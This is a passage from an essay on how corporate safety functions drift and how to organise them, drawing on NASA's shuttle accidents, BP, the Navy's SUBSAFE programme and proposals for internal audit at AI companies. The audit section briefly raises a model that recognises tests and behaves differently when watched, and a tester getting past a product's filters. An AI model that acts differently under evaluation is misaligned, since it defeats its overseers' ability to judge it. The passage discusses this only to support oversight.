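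An organisation could learn much more from near misses than from disasters, because near misses happen far more often, but only if its people count them as bad news. Damage to the space shuttle's O-rings was a near miss. NASA's engineers took each safe return with damaged O-rings as further evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, so their most informative data led them to the wrong conclusion.

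### How the safety function drifts too

A safety function is supposed to notice and resist an organisation's move away from safe practice. But it depends on the firm for money, staff and access, so the same pressures affect it.

The first change is often a cut in the safety function's funding. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that the safety workforce had shrunk at NASA headquarters and at the Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, while the number of flights was rising. The Chief Engineer, who had overall charge of safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The workforce had shrunk apparently because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after a few test flights and thought routine flying needed less checking.

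The scope of review can also narrow. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The director of safety at the Johnson centre proposed the change, and later said it was meant to streamline the system. A panel on crew safety had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but it lapsed around the time its chairman retired, and the body that absorbed it didn't take over its work. When managers and engineers discussed the cold on the night before Challenger's launch, nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

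After the Challenger accident, NASA created a new safety office at headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office never received the direct authority the Challenger inquiry had recommended, and that local safety offices still got most of their money from the activities they checked. During the 1990s NASA handed much of the safety work to contractors and cut the number of compulsory inspection points by more than half. By the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme was deciding how much safety oversight it needed.

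Staffing may change more subtly. The board found that careers in safety had lost prestige, which makes it harder to attract people whom engineers will listen to. A firm can also end up with mostly accommodating reviewers without intending to, simply because blunt ones leave sooner. In a hypothetical department of 20, half the reviewers are blunt at first. Each year, 30 percent of the blunt reviewers leave in frustration or are moved on by their managers, compared with 10 percent of the others. Even if the firm always hires equal numbers of each to replace them, the department will settle at 5 blunt reviewers and 15 accommodating ones.

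Waivers also tend to multiply. In 1985, after unusually severe O-ring damage, NASA imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger's. The presidential inquiry was indignant, but Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA meant a problem needed an extra review, and a signed waiver showed that the review had taken place, so following the procedure had become a way to keep flying with the problem.

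*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that by 1999 there were so many safety waivers that an independent team thought they made accepted risks "invisible" to shuttle managers. A later review found hundreds for parts that were no longer flying, and some 500 waivers remained after NASA cut the number. A manager who has to read hundreds of waivers, many of them obsolete, will find it hard to pick out the important ones.

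These changes compound. The imaginary check described at the start caught about 34 percent of hazards. If the chances of noticing, reporting and stopping a hazard each fall by a tenth every year, the check catches 24 percent after one year and 13 percent after three. Anyone looking at one step over one year would see only a modest decline, and the organisation chart might not have changed.

### The objection that drift is visible only in hindsight

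Every large organisation has shortcuts, budget cuts and ignored warnings, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find some and present them as a gradual slide towards disaster. If the accident hadn't happened, the same shortcuts might have passed for sensible savings. On this view, drift is a story that can be told after any accident but can't be used to predict one.

Some of the best support for the objection comes from people who write about drift. Rasmussen observes that workers rarely follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. Marais and Leveson say that organisations often notice an erosion of safety only after an accident. Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention to everything that went wrong and away from the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented.

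Her own findings show that the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in engineering charts for parts all over the shuttle, and that more than 700 parts were in the same category of seriousness as the boosters. NASA accepted flaws in many components, and two of those flaws destroyed shuttles. If normalisation was happening across the shuttle, it can't by itself explain why those two components failed and the others didn't. Marais likewise finds that the normalisation of deviance offers useful insights but has significant limitations as a basis for assessing risk.

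The Columbia board's agreement with Vaughan adds less support for her theory than it might seem to, because she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she describes in *NASA Revisited*. The board's evidence about budgets and inspections is still valuable, but the board already knew her theory when it interpreted that evidence.

The usual reply is that drift leaves measurable signs before anything goes wrong. The space shuttle is one good example. Only one of the first nine flights had damage to the O-rings in the joints between booster segments, the kind of joint that later failed on Challenger. The Presidential Commission found damage on more than half of the next 15 flights, which were the last before the disaster.

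The trend was suggestive at the time but not overwhelming. If nine damaged flights had been scattered at random among the first 24, one or none would have fallen in the first nine flights about 5 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the inquiry chose where to divide the record after seeing it. But the trend was easily strong enough to justify asking what had changed. One answer was that NASA had doubled the pressure in a leak test, which sometimes blew holes in the putty protecting the seals.

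Another warning sign was recognisable at the time. Engineers had predicted in writing that erosion of the main O-ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, would not exceed 0.070 inches. On a flight in 1985 it reached 0.171 inches, more than twice that limit. NASA responded with a launch constraint, but the project manager repeatedly waived it and the flights continued.

NASA also had warnings before the Columbia accident. In 1999, after several close calls, an independent team reported that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk, and that its safety organisation wasn't independent enough. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also describes a 1996 review in which NASA's outside advisory panel concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks, so competent reviewers disagreed about the same programme within three years. The 1999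 team also found weaknesses in the organisation without identifying the foam problem.

Dulac and colleagues looked for better warning signs with a larger model, which simulated the independent technical authority that NASA planned after the Columbia accident. They ran it 200 times with slightly different assumptions. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, but its effectiveness slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the rest, the authority lost its credibility, accidents became frequent, and overwhelmed staff issued waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

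In a simulation, the number of waivers was a poor early warning because it rose sharply only once risk was climbing. The backlog of incidents under investigation rose sooner. Reviewers with too many cases cut corners, their fixes worked less well, and more incidents followed. From the same simulation, the researchers also suggested using staff turnover and job applications to track whether the safety body could still recruit excellent people. The backlog and recruitment measures are sensible candidates, but the researchers acknowledged that they still had to evaluate them on the real system.

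Any such measure can also mislead once people have a reason to improve it. Marais and Leveson describe firms that reward the workers who report the fewest incidents, which teaches them not to report. When the US aviation regulator gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to a sixth. The number of actual near-collisions is very unlikely to have changed that much. Likewise, a small backlog may mean that a firm has few problems or that its staff have stopped reporting them.

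The reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Nobody can tell from a firm's shortcuts which of them will end in disaster, and a fair test of the early signs would have to include organisations that showed them and never had an accident, which case studies of disasters leave out. But the objection hardly applies to a limit that a firm writes down beforehand. A firm can keep its original safety standard on file and compare each release with that standard rather than with the previous release. It can also count reviewers per release. If it goes from 10 reviewers for 5 releases a year to 12 reviewers for 12 releases, anyone can see, without waiting for an accident, that its safety department has grown while the attention each release gets has halved.

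Such figures are useful only if someone puts them together and has the authority to act on them. The director of quality at Marshall agreed after the disaster that his organisation already had the O-ring data. He said that it "just jumps off the page at you" when assembled properly, which nobody had done.

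## The case for a separate safety function with authority of its own

Supporters of separation think we should expect failures like Marshall's when the people who hold the evidence answer to the people who run the project. They want the evidence to reach the top of the firm without going through the project's managers, and they want the people who present it to have enough power that a project manager can't simply overrule them.

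### Hopkins on warnings that never reach the top

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has written books about two disasters at the oil company BP. The first, an explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, killed 15 people, according to *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (Merritt, 2007), given to Congress after the official investigation.

Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and vessels. A site with a good personal safety record can still be close to a process safety disaster. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, the process safety manager at Texas City had no direct line to the head of the site and reported instead to a health, safety and environment manager who did not understand process safety and had little interest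 in learning about it. Personal safety was the only safety measure in the incentive scheme, so that manager had little reason to pass on a warning about the plant. BP had a corporate vice-president for health and safety, but the refinery had no reporting line to that office.

In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Hopkins told Kerin that staff in hazardous businesses are almost always under pressure to work faster and cut costs, which biases their risk assessments towards the quickest or cheapest option. Some technical staff will see that the option is too risky, but they usually report to fairly junior business managers, so their concerns don't reach anyone higher up. When senior executives then ask for assurance that all is well, their subordinates feel enormous pressure to provide it.

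Experience doesn't correct the bias, because major accidents are rare. Hopkins points out in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (2014) that drillers who rely on one barrier in a well, where theory requires two or three, will find that one has always been enough.

The length of the reporting chain matters, as well as the goals of the people in it. Suppose a warning must pass through four managers, each with an 80 percent chance of passing it on at full strength. It reaches the chief executive intact only 41 percent of the time. With two such managers, the figure is 64 percent, and with two safety managers who each have a 95 percent chance, it is 90 percent.

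Hopkins proposes a separate engineering or process risk function whose head answers directly to the chief executive. Its members would still work inside the business units, but more senior people in the function would judge their performance, and they could not earn bonuses based on production, profit or cost reduction. Keeping them in the units partly answers the worry that independent reviewers will miss what engineers tell each other informally.

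He has little patience with campaigns to change how front-line workers feel about safety. He thinks a firm's leaders can control what staff do far more easily than what they think. He compares this to seat belts, which many drivers thought fussy until the law required them and which most now consider sensible.

### BP's two attempts at reform

BP has tried both a weak and a strong form of this remedy. The weak form came after the Texas City explosion, when BP set up a board to oversee its US operations and a system to keep its corporate directors better informed about refinery safety (Claims Journal, 2007). These changes gave the company's leaders more information but left the specialists lower down in the same position. Hopkins describes BP's process safety experts before 2010 as having very little power and answering to commercial managers who tended to put production ahead of engineering.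 In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator fined BP $87 million for failing to address problems identified after the explosion, according to OE Digital's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*.

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. That September BP announced a new Safety & Operational Risk function that would report directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley (*Dudley sets up new safety and risk unit and signals sweeping changes*, 2010). The function would place its own experts in refineries and exploration projects, with authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities. A spokesman told Claims Journal (2010) that this power to intervene within each business unit made the new safety chief's role stronger than previous ones. Dudley also made all bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 depend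 on safety, according to Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011).

The new function was responsible both for making sure that operations met common standards and for auditing whether they did. It therefore combined the second and third lines of the three lines model and would partly be checking its own work.

Hopkins told Kerin that the design led to a significant improvement in process safety. BP's figures are consistent with that. BP's *Safety* reports that the number of serious leaks and similar process safety events generally fell over the 12 years to 2024, apart from 2019. There were 38 in 2024, and the most serious kind fell from nine to three in a year. BP counted 27 events in total in 2025. But these are the company's own counts, they leave out some recently acquired businesses, and they aren't adjusted for changes in how much BP operates. We also can't tell from them how much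 of the improvement was due to the reporting line rather than to the new bonuses or the shock of the accident, which might have improved safety under almost any structure.

The structure seems to have weakened. In 2013 the head of safety and operational risk was still an executive vice-president who reported to Dudley, according to ISHN's *BP names new safety head* (2013). BP (2016) then announced that a new deputy chief executive, who had been running its oil and gas production business, would oversee safety and operational risk along with strategy, technology and corporate governance. BP's most senior safety executive is now a senior vice-president, a rank below executive vice-president, whose remit also includes carbon (Bitar, in *Here is how bp thinks about safety*). The same person has held the post since March 2020, according to University of Aberdeen (2025). The job no longer has the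 prominence that BP gave it in 2010, though a lower title doesn't prove a loss of influence, since a trusted senior vice-president may get more of a chief executive's attention than an unpopular executive vice-president.

In September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two BP employees and caused about $597 million in property damage, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024). In the 12 hours before the fire, more than 3,700 alarms overwhelmed the operators. Chemistry World reported that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not developed new safeguards. One accident can't prove that the reforms had worn off, but Hopkins himself expects them to. He says firms change after an accident that threatens their existence, but only until memories fade and people move on.

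### NASA's technical authority

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a similar remedy, an independent technical authority. This engineering office outside the shuttle programme would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers from them. Before Challenger, the manager of the booster project had repeatedly waived a constraint on his own project. Under the board's plan, he would have needed approval from this office, which gained nothing from the launch.

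The authority would also analyse hazards and trends, verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. This last power mattered because shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so the strikes no longer set off the reviews that a safety problem would have. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control over the programme's safety staff.

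NASA made its Chief Engineer the technical authority. The Chief Engineer delegated this authority to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, who had their own management chain and budget. Engineers called "trusted agents" did much of the detailed work for the warrant holders while still working on the projects.

NASA soon altered this design. Its 2007 rules for managing spaceflight programmes passed engineering authority from the Chief Engineer through the directors of NASA's centres to engineers at each centre, with parallel authorities for safety and for crew health. All of these technical authorities still drew their power from the head of NASA, not from the project. But a project manager who disagreed with one of them could go ahead "at risk" while the dispute moved up the hierarchy, provided that the next level knew. The change put people with this authority closer to the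 work, which should help them notice problems. It also gave a larger role to centre directors, who have their own reasons to want their centres' projects to succeed.

### How the MIT researchers expected the authority to fail

NASA asked for an assessment of the original design, and Dulac and colleagues began by listing four general ways in which it could go wrong:

- the authority approves something unsafe;
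- it forbids something safe;
- it takes too long to decide;
- it makes a good decision that has too little effect on what engineers build and fly.

An accident inquiry would look for the first and last of these. The other two are failures of excessive caution, and the researchers count them as safety risks because an authority that blocks or delays too much loses the support it depends on. A reviewer who wins a dispute over a harmless part may be less likely to win the next one.

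The team then applied the four failures to each part of NASA involved in safety decisions and identified about 250 specific risks, few of which were easy to dismiss. They sorted the risks into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that NASA's ordinary procedures could handle. Their computer model covered about three-quarters of the risks, so they could use it to estimate which of those mattered most.

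The 200 simulation runs described earlier varied the authority's starting conditions, such as its resources and staffing, by up to 30 percent in either direction. In the minority of runs where the authority collapsed, accidents made safety urgent again and NASA put more resources into it, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well. In the successful runs, the authority's effectiveness eventually settled at a level set by the quality of the safety analyses it received from employees outside the authority.

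The design was weakest in its trusted agents, who lacked the warrant holders' protection from budget and schedule pressure because they also worked for the projects. An authority can be independent at the top and still depend on project staff for nearly everything it knows. If it hires its own analysts instead, it risks losing touch with the work. Because investigations piled up in the simulation, the researchers also suggested spreading technical decisions more widely.

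The success rate of more than three-quarters describes how the model behaves when its inputs vary around values the researchers chose. It isn't an estimate of a real authority's chance of success. It is mainly useful for showing that modest differences in staffing and support at the start can lead to very different outcomes years later.

A later study, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), modeled the development of new spacecraft with help from 44 NASA employees. Giving safety advocates more influence over decisions greatly improved safety in the model and slightly worsened cost and schedule. Enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but greatly harmed safety. Giving safety work higher priority reduced costs, because good advice early in the design meant less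 rework. If real projects behave like this, a separate safety function would add little cost or delay. The saving depends on early advice, though, and a reviewer who first sees a product in the week before release can do little except delay it.

### SUBSAFE

The Columbia board had a working example in mind. On 10 April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that testing not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, and at that rate more than 400 of the 3,000 could have been defective.

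The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme within two months. The programme aims only to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure that the crew can get back to the surface if some gets in. A submarine needs a certificate before it can dive without restriction. To get one, the builders must prove that every critical part meets the requirements, using objective evidence such as test results and inspection records rather than an engineer's confidence that a joint is sound.

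Three parties share the power:

| Party | What it controls | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and the choice among technically acceptable options | Relax a safety requirement |
| Technical authority | The requirements, and which options are acceptable | Run the project or certify its own decisions |
| Safety office | Audits and checks on the evidence of compliance | Redesign the submarine |

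Suppose a submarine valve fails its test a week before sea trials. The programme manager wants to sail on time and believes the valve is good enough. The technical authority may accept it with a shallower limit on diving depth, or may insist on a replacement. If the authority accepts the valve, the safety office must still agree that the evidence supports the exception. The manager can choose a shallower dive or a later one, but not a deep dive on time. According to the Columbia board, managers could not adapt a requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the safety office, and the Navy granted few waivers.

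The arrangement also gives each party a manageable job. The programme manager doesn't have to weigh a missed deadline against a flood, because the safety office has already ruled out the options that could cause one. The safety office doesn't write the requirements, so it has no design decisions of its own to defend.

SUBSAFE's record looks excellent. Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 in the following 40 years, but it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented.

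Luck can't explain a drop of that size, but better submarines might. Most of the 16 losses date from before the end of the Second World War. Between the war and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: the Cochino to fire and explosions in 1949, the Stickleback to a collision in 1958, and the Thresher. Only the Thresher's loss was the kind SUBSAFE exists to prevent. The Navy therefore had one such loss in the 18 years between the war and the programme, and none in the 40 years after the programme began. If a single loss were equally likely to happen at any time in those 58 years, there would be about a 31 percent chance of it happening in the first 18. The comparison is even weaker than this suggests, because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to the Thresher's loss, so the earlier period was bound to end with one.

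The better evidence for SUBSAFE is that it deals directly with what went wrong in 1963. A shipyard can no longer test one joint in 20, find that a seventh of the sample is bad, and send the vessel to sea because the schedule doesn't allow for more. The Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines while SUBSAFE was in place, which shows that modern technology alone wasn't enough to make submarines safe. But that comparison is weaker evidence for the programme, because fires and explosions caused most of those losses and SUBSAFE is about flooding.

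The Navy also has advantages that a company would struggle to copy. It doesn't sell submarines, and no competitor will launch first if it waits. The Columbia board found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. Navy engineers also know what they are trying to prevent and can measure whether a pipe joint will hold, whereas an AI company often can't predict what a dangerous model will do.

### Internal audit at AI companies

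A weaker form of separation would give AI companies an independent source of information without giving the safety function a veto. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that these companies should have internal auditors who report to the board, because directors mostly work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The head of audit would tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

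Schuett argues that auditors could find weaknesses in how a company manages risk, give the board a more accurate picture, and offer employees a trusted place to report misconduct. The paper gives several examples of such weaknesses in safety testing. A company may not test for some dangerous abilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who build a model often test it during training and may unintentionally play down bad results. Most tests also record only how a model behaves, which would be a poor guide if the model could recognise a test and behave differently. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff take the company's safety rules seriously or follow them only as a formality, which is tempting when an honest answer might mean an expensive pause.

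Schuett also admits that audit creates friction, that few people know both AI and auditing, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. This last problem is called capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of the people they review.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors in such a function could examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay current the longest, but they can miss whether procedures work in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for risks and incidents, yet it had not fixed a known weakness in its software.

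How much assurance auditors can give depends on what they are allowed to see. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, but auditors need interviews, incident records and technical logs to see what it does. The most useful material is also the most dangerous to leak, so Gomez and colleagues suggest limited and monitored access. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI giving Apollo Research restricted, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. They think the most flexible arrangement is to have an employee as head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. They also warn against letting staff audit controls they helped to design until a cooling-off period has passed.

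Timing is a harder problem. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. One such audit would take up 38 to 51 percent of that interval. Internal audit is therefore better suited to checking whether a company's release process works than to checking a particular release.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already pushes companies in this direction. Signatories commit to assigning responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment. Both papers' arguments rest on practice in other industries, and when Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function to study.

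### Which powers protect which step

These proposals come from different industries but rely on much the same set of powers. Few of them include the whole set.

| Power | Example | Step it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Own reporting line | BP's 2010 safety function; auditors who report to a board | Reporting |
| Own budget | NASA's warrant holders | Noticing |
| Appointment, appraisal and dismissal outside the project's control | Safety staff whose own seniors judge their work | Reporting |
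| Veto | SUBSAFE certification; BP's power to intervene | Stopping |
| Control of waivers | SUBSAFE; the Columbia board's technical authority | Stopping |

Control of waivers helps reviewers stop a single release, and it is also the power that most directly addresses drift in safety standards. If a project can't rewrite its own requirements, each exception remains visible as an exception and is less likely to become the standard a year later.

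Dismissal gets the least attention, although a reviewer who fears being fired may never use a veto. Hopkins would stop business managers from appraising safety staff, but his proposed reporting line still ends with the chief executive, who could presumably remove the head of the safety function.

Noticing problems has the least protection. A budget pays for analysts and tests, but it can't make an engineer mention a worry, and the other powers help little with that. Hopkins and BP tried to solve this by placing safety staff inside operating units, and NASA tried using trusted agents. Both are attempts to restore the closeness to the work that separation tends to remove.

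### When the chief executive wants the release too

In most firms, even a separate reporting line ends with someone who is responsible for sales as well as safety. In the opening example, the executive who promised the release date could easily have been the chief executive. Moving the tester into an independent department would then change who passes the warning on, but it would still go to the person who promised the date.

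The imaginary check described at the start caught about 34 percent of hazards. If a separate reporting line raises the chance of reporting from 0.7 to 0.95, the check catches 46 percent. But if the chief executive would act on only one warning in five when acting is very expensive, the same reform raises the share caught from 11 percent to 15 percent. Better reporting therefore helps most when the chief executive is willing to act on warnings.

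Defenders of separation can reply that a project manager whose bonus depends on one launch may gamble with the company's future, but a chief executive has the whole company to lose. Texas City fits this argument because warnings there had no good route to anyone with that wider view. A chief executive who receives a clear warning also finds it harder to claim ignorance later.

Hopkins is less optimistic about the people at the top than his remedy might suggest. He told Kerin that boards tend to accept reassuring reports uncritically, and that some avoid asking too much for fear of being held accountable after an accident. He cites Boeing's leaders as a recent example of failing to manage major risks, and complains that top executives' bonuses depend largely on the share price. Reporting to the board, as Schuett proposes, gives the decision to people under less pressure to meet a launch date,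 but directors also have commercial concerns.

A firm can make it more awkward to overrule its reviewers by changing what happens when nobody acts. If reviewers only advise, a product goes out unless someone intervenes. Under a certification rule like SUBSAFE's, the product can't go out until someone signs, so a chief executive who wants to release it anyway has to break a written rule, probably in front of witnesses. That should discourage a leader who is tempted to let a doubtful release slip through. A determined leader can still change the rule or replace the person who won't sign, unless someone outside the firm would penalize that.

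## The case for building safety work into product teams

People who want safety work done inside product teams think most safety functions lack knowledge more than power. Requiring a reviewer's signature before a product ships gives the reviewer power but no knowledge of the product. A reviewer in a separate department often works from documents the product team wrote, sees the product late, and can do little except approve or object.

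### The cost of arriving late

In the opening example, the tester found a way past the filters four days before release. Suppose an engineer had picked that kind of filter three months earlier because it was quick to build, and had wondered aloud whether someone could get round it. A safety specialist on the team might have heard the remark, and switching to a sturdier design then would have taken two days. A separate reviewer would see a test report that mentioned neither the remark nor the sturdier design, and by then switching would take two weeks.

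Hazards found early are also easier to get fixed. An executive who would refuse to delay a launch by two weeks may readily agree to two extra days of engineering. Safety staff who join at the design stage can therefore prevent some of the high-stakes confrontations in which a safety function is most likely to fail.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical firm, 100 serious hazards arise during design and safety staff inside the product teams get 60 of them fixed before the final review. If that review catches 34 percent of the other 40, like the imaginary check described at the start, the firm deals with about 73 hazards in all, compared with 34 without the early work. Even if working inside the teams makes reviewers timid and lowers the chance of a frank report from 0.7 to 0.5, the total is still about 70.

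The weakness in this calculation is that the 60 hazards are probably the ones that were easy to fix. The other 40 will include most of the hazards nobody wanted to fix, and timid final reviewers are likely to do worse on these than on an average hazard.

### Cold water and an empty gun

David Woods, who studies accidents and decision-making at Ohio State University, advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Congressional staff checking NASA's reforms then asked him how to design a safety office that worked. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) admits he had no ready answer and begins by explaining why the job is hard.

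Woods describes the problem with a safety office as "cold water and an empty gun". The cold water is the office's questions, which halt work that managers want to finish. The gun is empty because the office has little to offer when those managers ask how to make the work safer within their limits of time and money. As a result, managers learn to bypass the office.

At the imaginary AI company, the product team might accept that its filter is weak and ask for one that blocks the trick without refusing ordinary customers. If the reviewers reply that this is the team's problem, the team learns only that talking to reviewers takes time. The team has a reason to call them earlier next time if they can lend two engineers who have solved the problem on another product.

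Woods thinks a safety organisation succeeds when it is:

- independent, meaning that it challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk, has direct funding of its own, and has leaders who are chosen and held to account outside the normal chain of command;
- involved, meaning that it takes part in selected everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and defining anomalies;
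- informed, meaning that it finds out for itself how people actually do the work and how that is changing;
- informative, meaning that it uses what it learns to correct the organisation's picture of its risks and to direct help to the weak points.

These requirements conflict. If a group challenges senior managers with unwelcome news, they may keep it out of real decisions and busy with irrelevant statistics. Having a voice at the top can also cut the group off from operations, where most of the information is. But a group that takes part in everyday decisions may find it harder to keep the fresh view that made it useful.

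To address the empty gun problem, Woods proposes letting the safety group control substantial resources and decide how to invest them, for instance in training staff to respond to anomalies. This control matters most under heavy production pressure, because "safety investments are most important when least affordable". Woods acknowledges that the proposal asks leaders to fund a group whose job is to question their decisions.

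Woods wants a "quasi-independent" safety group rather than safety staff merged into product teams. The group would have the control over technical standards and waivers that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical authority. But Woods rejects full separation, because a group that keeps statistics from afar can't know enough to be useful.

Woods supports this middle position with an analogy to fisheries. Each boat gains by catching more, but together they may destroy the stock. Likewise, each manager under pressure gains by using up a little of the safety margin that everyone relies on. Elinor Ostrom's research found that several overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource well, and that the standard remedy, a central authority that gives orders, works badly. The analogy is suggestive but imperfect, because fishers suffer when the fish run out, whereas the victims of a firm's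 accidents may have no connection with it. Woods also doesn't compare organisations that meet the four requirements with others that don't.

### Safety work that makes nothing safer

A safety office that can't help with the product may still produce a lot of paperwork. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. It is extremely hard to show that an organisation has prevented injuries, so evidence of activity takes the place of evidence of safety. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though one that organisations may need because without it they couldn't convince outsiders that they were doing enough, and so couldn't carry on their business.

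*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, lists the four kinds of safety work in their model:

- social, which affirms that the organisation values safety;
- demonstrated, which proves safety to outsiders;
- administrative, which sets and follows rules;
- physical, which changes the work environment.

The blogger objects that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these things. Either way, much of what safety staff do could leave the hazards unchanged.

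Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied how safety staff spend their time. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals monthly for six months, and a researcher observed for more than 240 hours. The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and often couldn't say what a task was for. The researchers report an absence of work directed at reducing risks to workers.

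*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) found no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety record, though this may be partly because such an effect is hard to measure. It also explains why safety work tends to become paperwork. Inquiries that raise new questions create open items, which make managers look bad to outsiders, so safety staff come to prefer tasks they can tick off. Provan and colleagues would rather place safety staff locally, "not hidden in back offices", where they can watch everyday work and help teams get more time or staff.

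The observations of the 12 professionals weaken the case for embedding, though. The professionals were already closely aligned with line managers, and the managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice, so distance from management can't explain why they did so little to reduce risk. They also dealt with ordinary workplace safety, so the study is at best indirect evidence about people who test AI models.

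### Procedures on paper and in practice

Reviewers who depend on documents also need to know how well the documents describe the work. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2024) proposes checking this by comparing three versions of safety engineering. Practice "as desired" consists of the objectives that should make a product acceptably safe. Practice "as required" is what engineers are supposed to do under published standards and company procedures, and practice "as observed" is what they actually do.

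An analyst draws each version as a diagram, recording what every activity needs and produces, who does it, when and by what method. The analyst then compares the diagrams and colours each link green, amber or red for full, partial or no agreement. The comparison helps locate the fault. A checklist may help if engineers are ignoring a sound procedure, but it will only preserve a bad one that they already follow. Engineers who depart from a procedure may also be fixing its flaws without saying so.

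The article's only result concerns a written standard. Osborne and colleagues derived seven criteria from the principle that software safety requirements should address the software's contribution to hazards. ARP 4754A, an aviation standard, fully met one of them. It also relied on some documents without stating which activity should produce them. The researchers accept that companies might reasonably fill such gaps themselves.

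In the doctoral thesis *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, Osborne (2024) applied the method more fully to software for a military aircraft. It wasn't feasible to watch the engineers at work, so Osborne interviewed two employees, and the "observed" practice is what they said they did.

One of them, the software team's leader, said that the original safety requirements merely restated existing ones and that people saw them as a waste of time. The software design authority was content to drop them, but a customer objected, so the company reworked them. The leader thought the rework didn't make the product safer but did let the customer see how safe it was. The company also changed its process for writing such requirements without updating the process documents, so a reviewer who read only those documents would have studied a procedure no longer in use.

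The team leader credited the software's quality to "great engineers doing the right thing", which is close to the ideal of building safety into delivery. But an earlier analysis had considered only failures outside the software, such as the loss of a signal, and not failures the software itself might cause. Good engineers can all overlook the same problem, and their own teammates are poorly placed to notice it.

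### When an independent risk manager fails

Separate reviewers can fail for reasons other than distance. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) uses a model to show when an independent risk manager stops restraining a trader. It was written after the credit crisis exposed weak risk control at large banks.

The trader picks one of two assets, and the risk manager approves or rejects the choice. Each asset makes money in one of two equally likely situations and loses money in the other. The assets have the same average value, but asset 1 has bigger gains and bigger losses. Before choosing, both people see a signal of which situation is coming, which is right with probability p, where p is more than a half. When the signal favours asset 2, the bank is better off with it, but asset 1 is tempting to the trader, who shares in gains and not in losses.

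If the chosen asset succeeds, the trader earns g₁ or g₂ and the risk manager earns h₁ or h₂. After the trader has chosen, the risk manager learns the cost of the capital that the investment would tie up, and approves only if the expected reward exceeds that cost. F(x) is the chance that the cost is below x. The trader picks asset 2, as the bank would want, if

p · F(p · h₂) · g₂ > (1 − p) · F((1 − p) · h₁) · g₁

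Each side multiplies the chance that the asset succeeds, the chance that the risk manager approves it, and the trader's reward. The risk manager is less willing to approve an asset that will probably fail, which gives the trader a reason to choose the better one.

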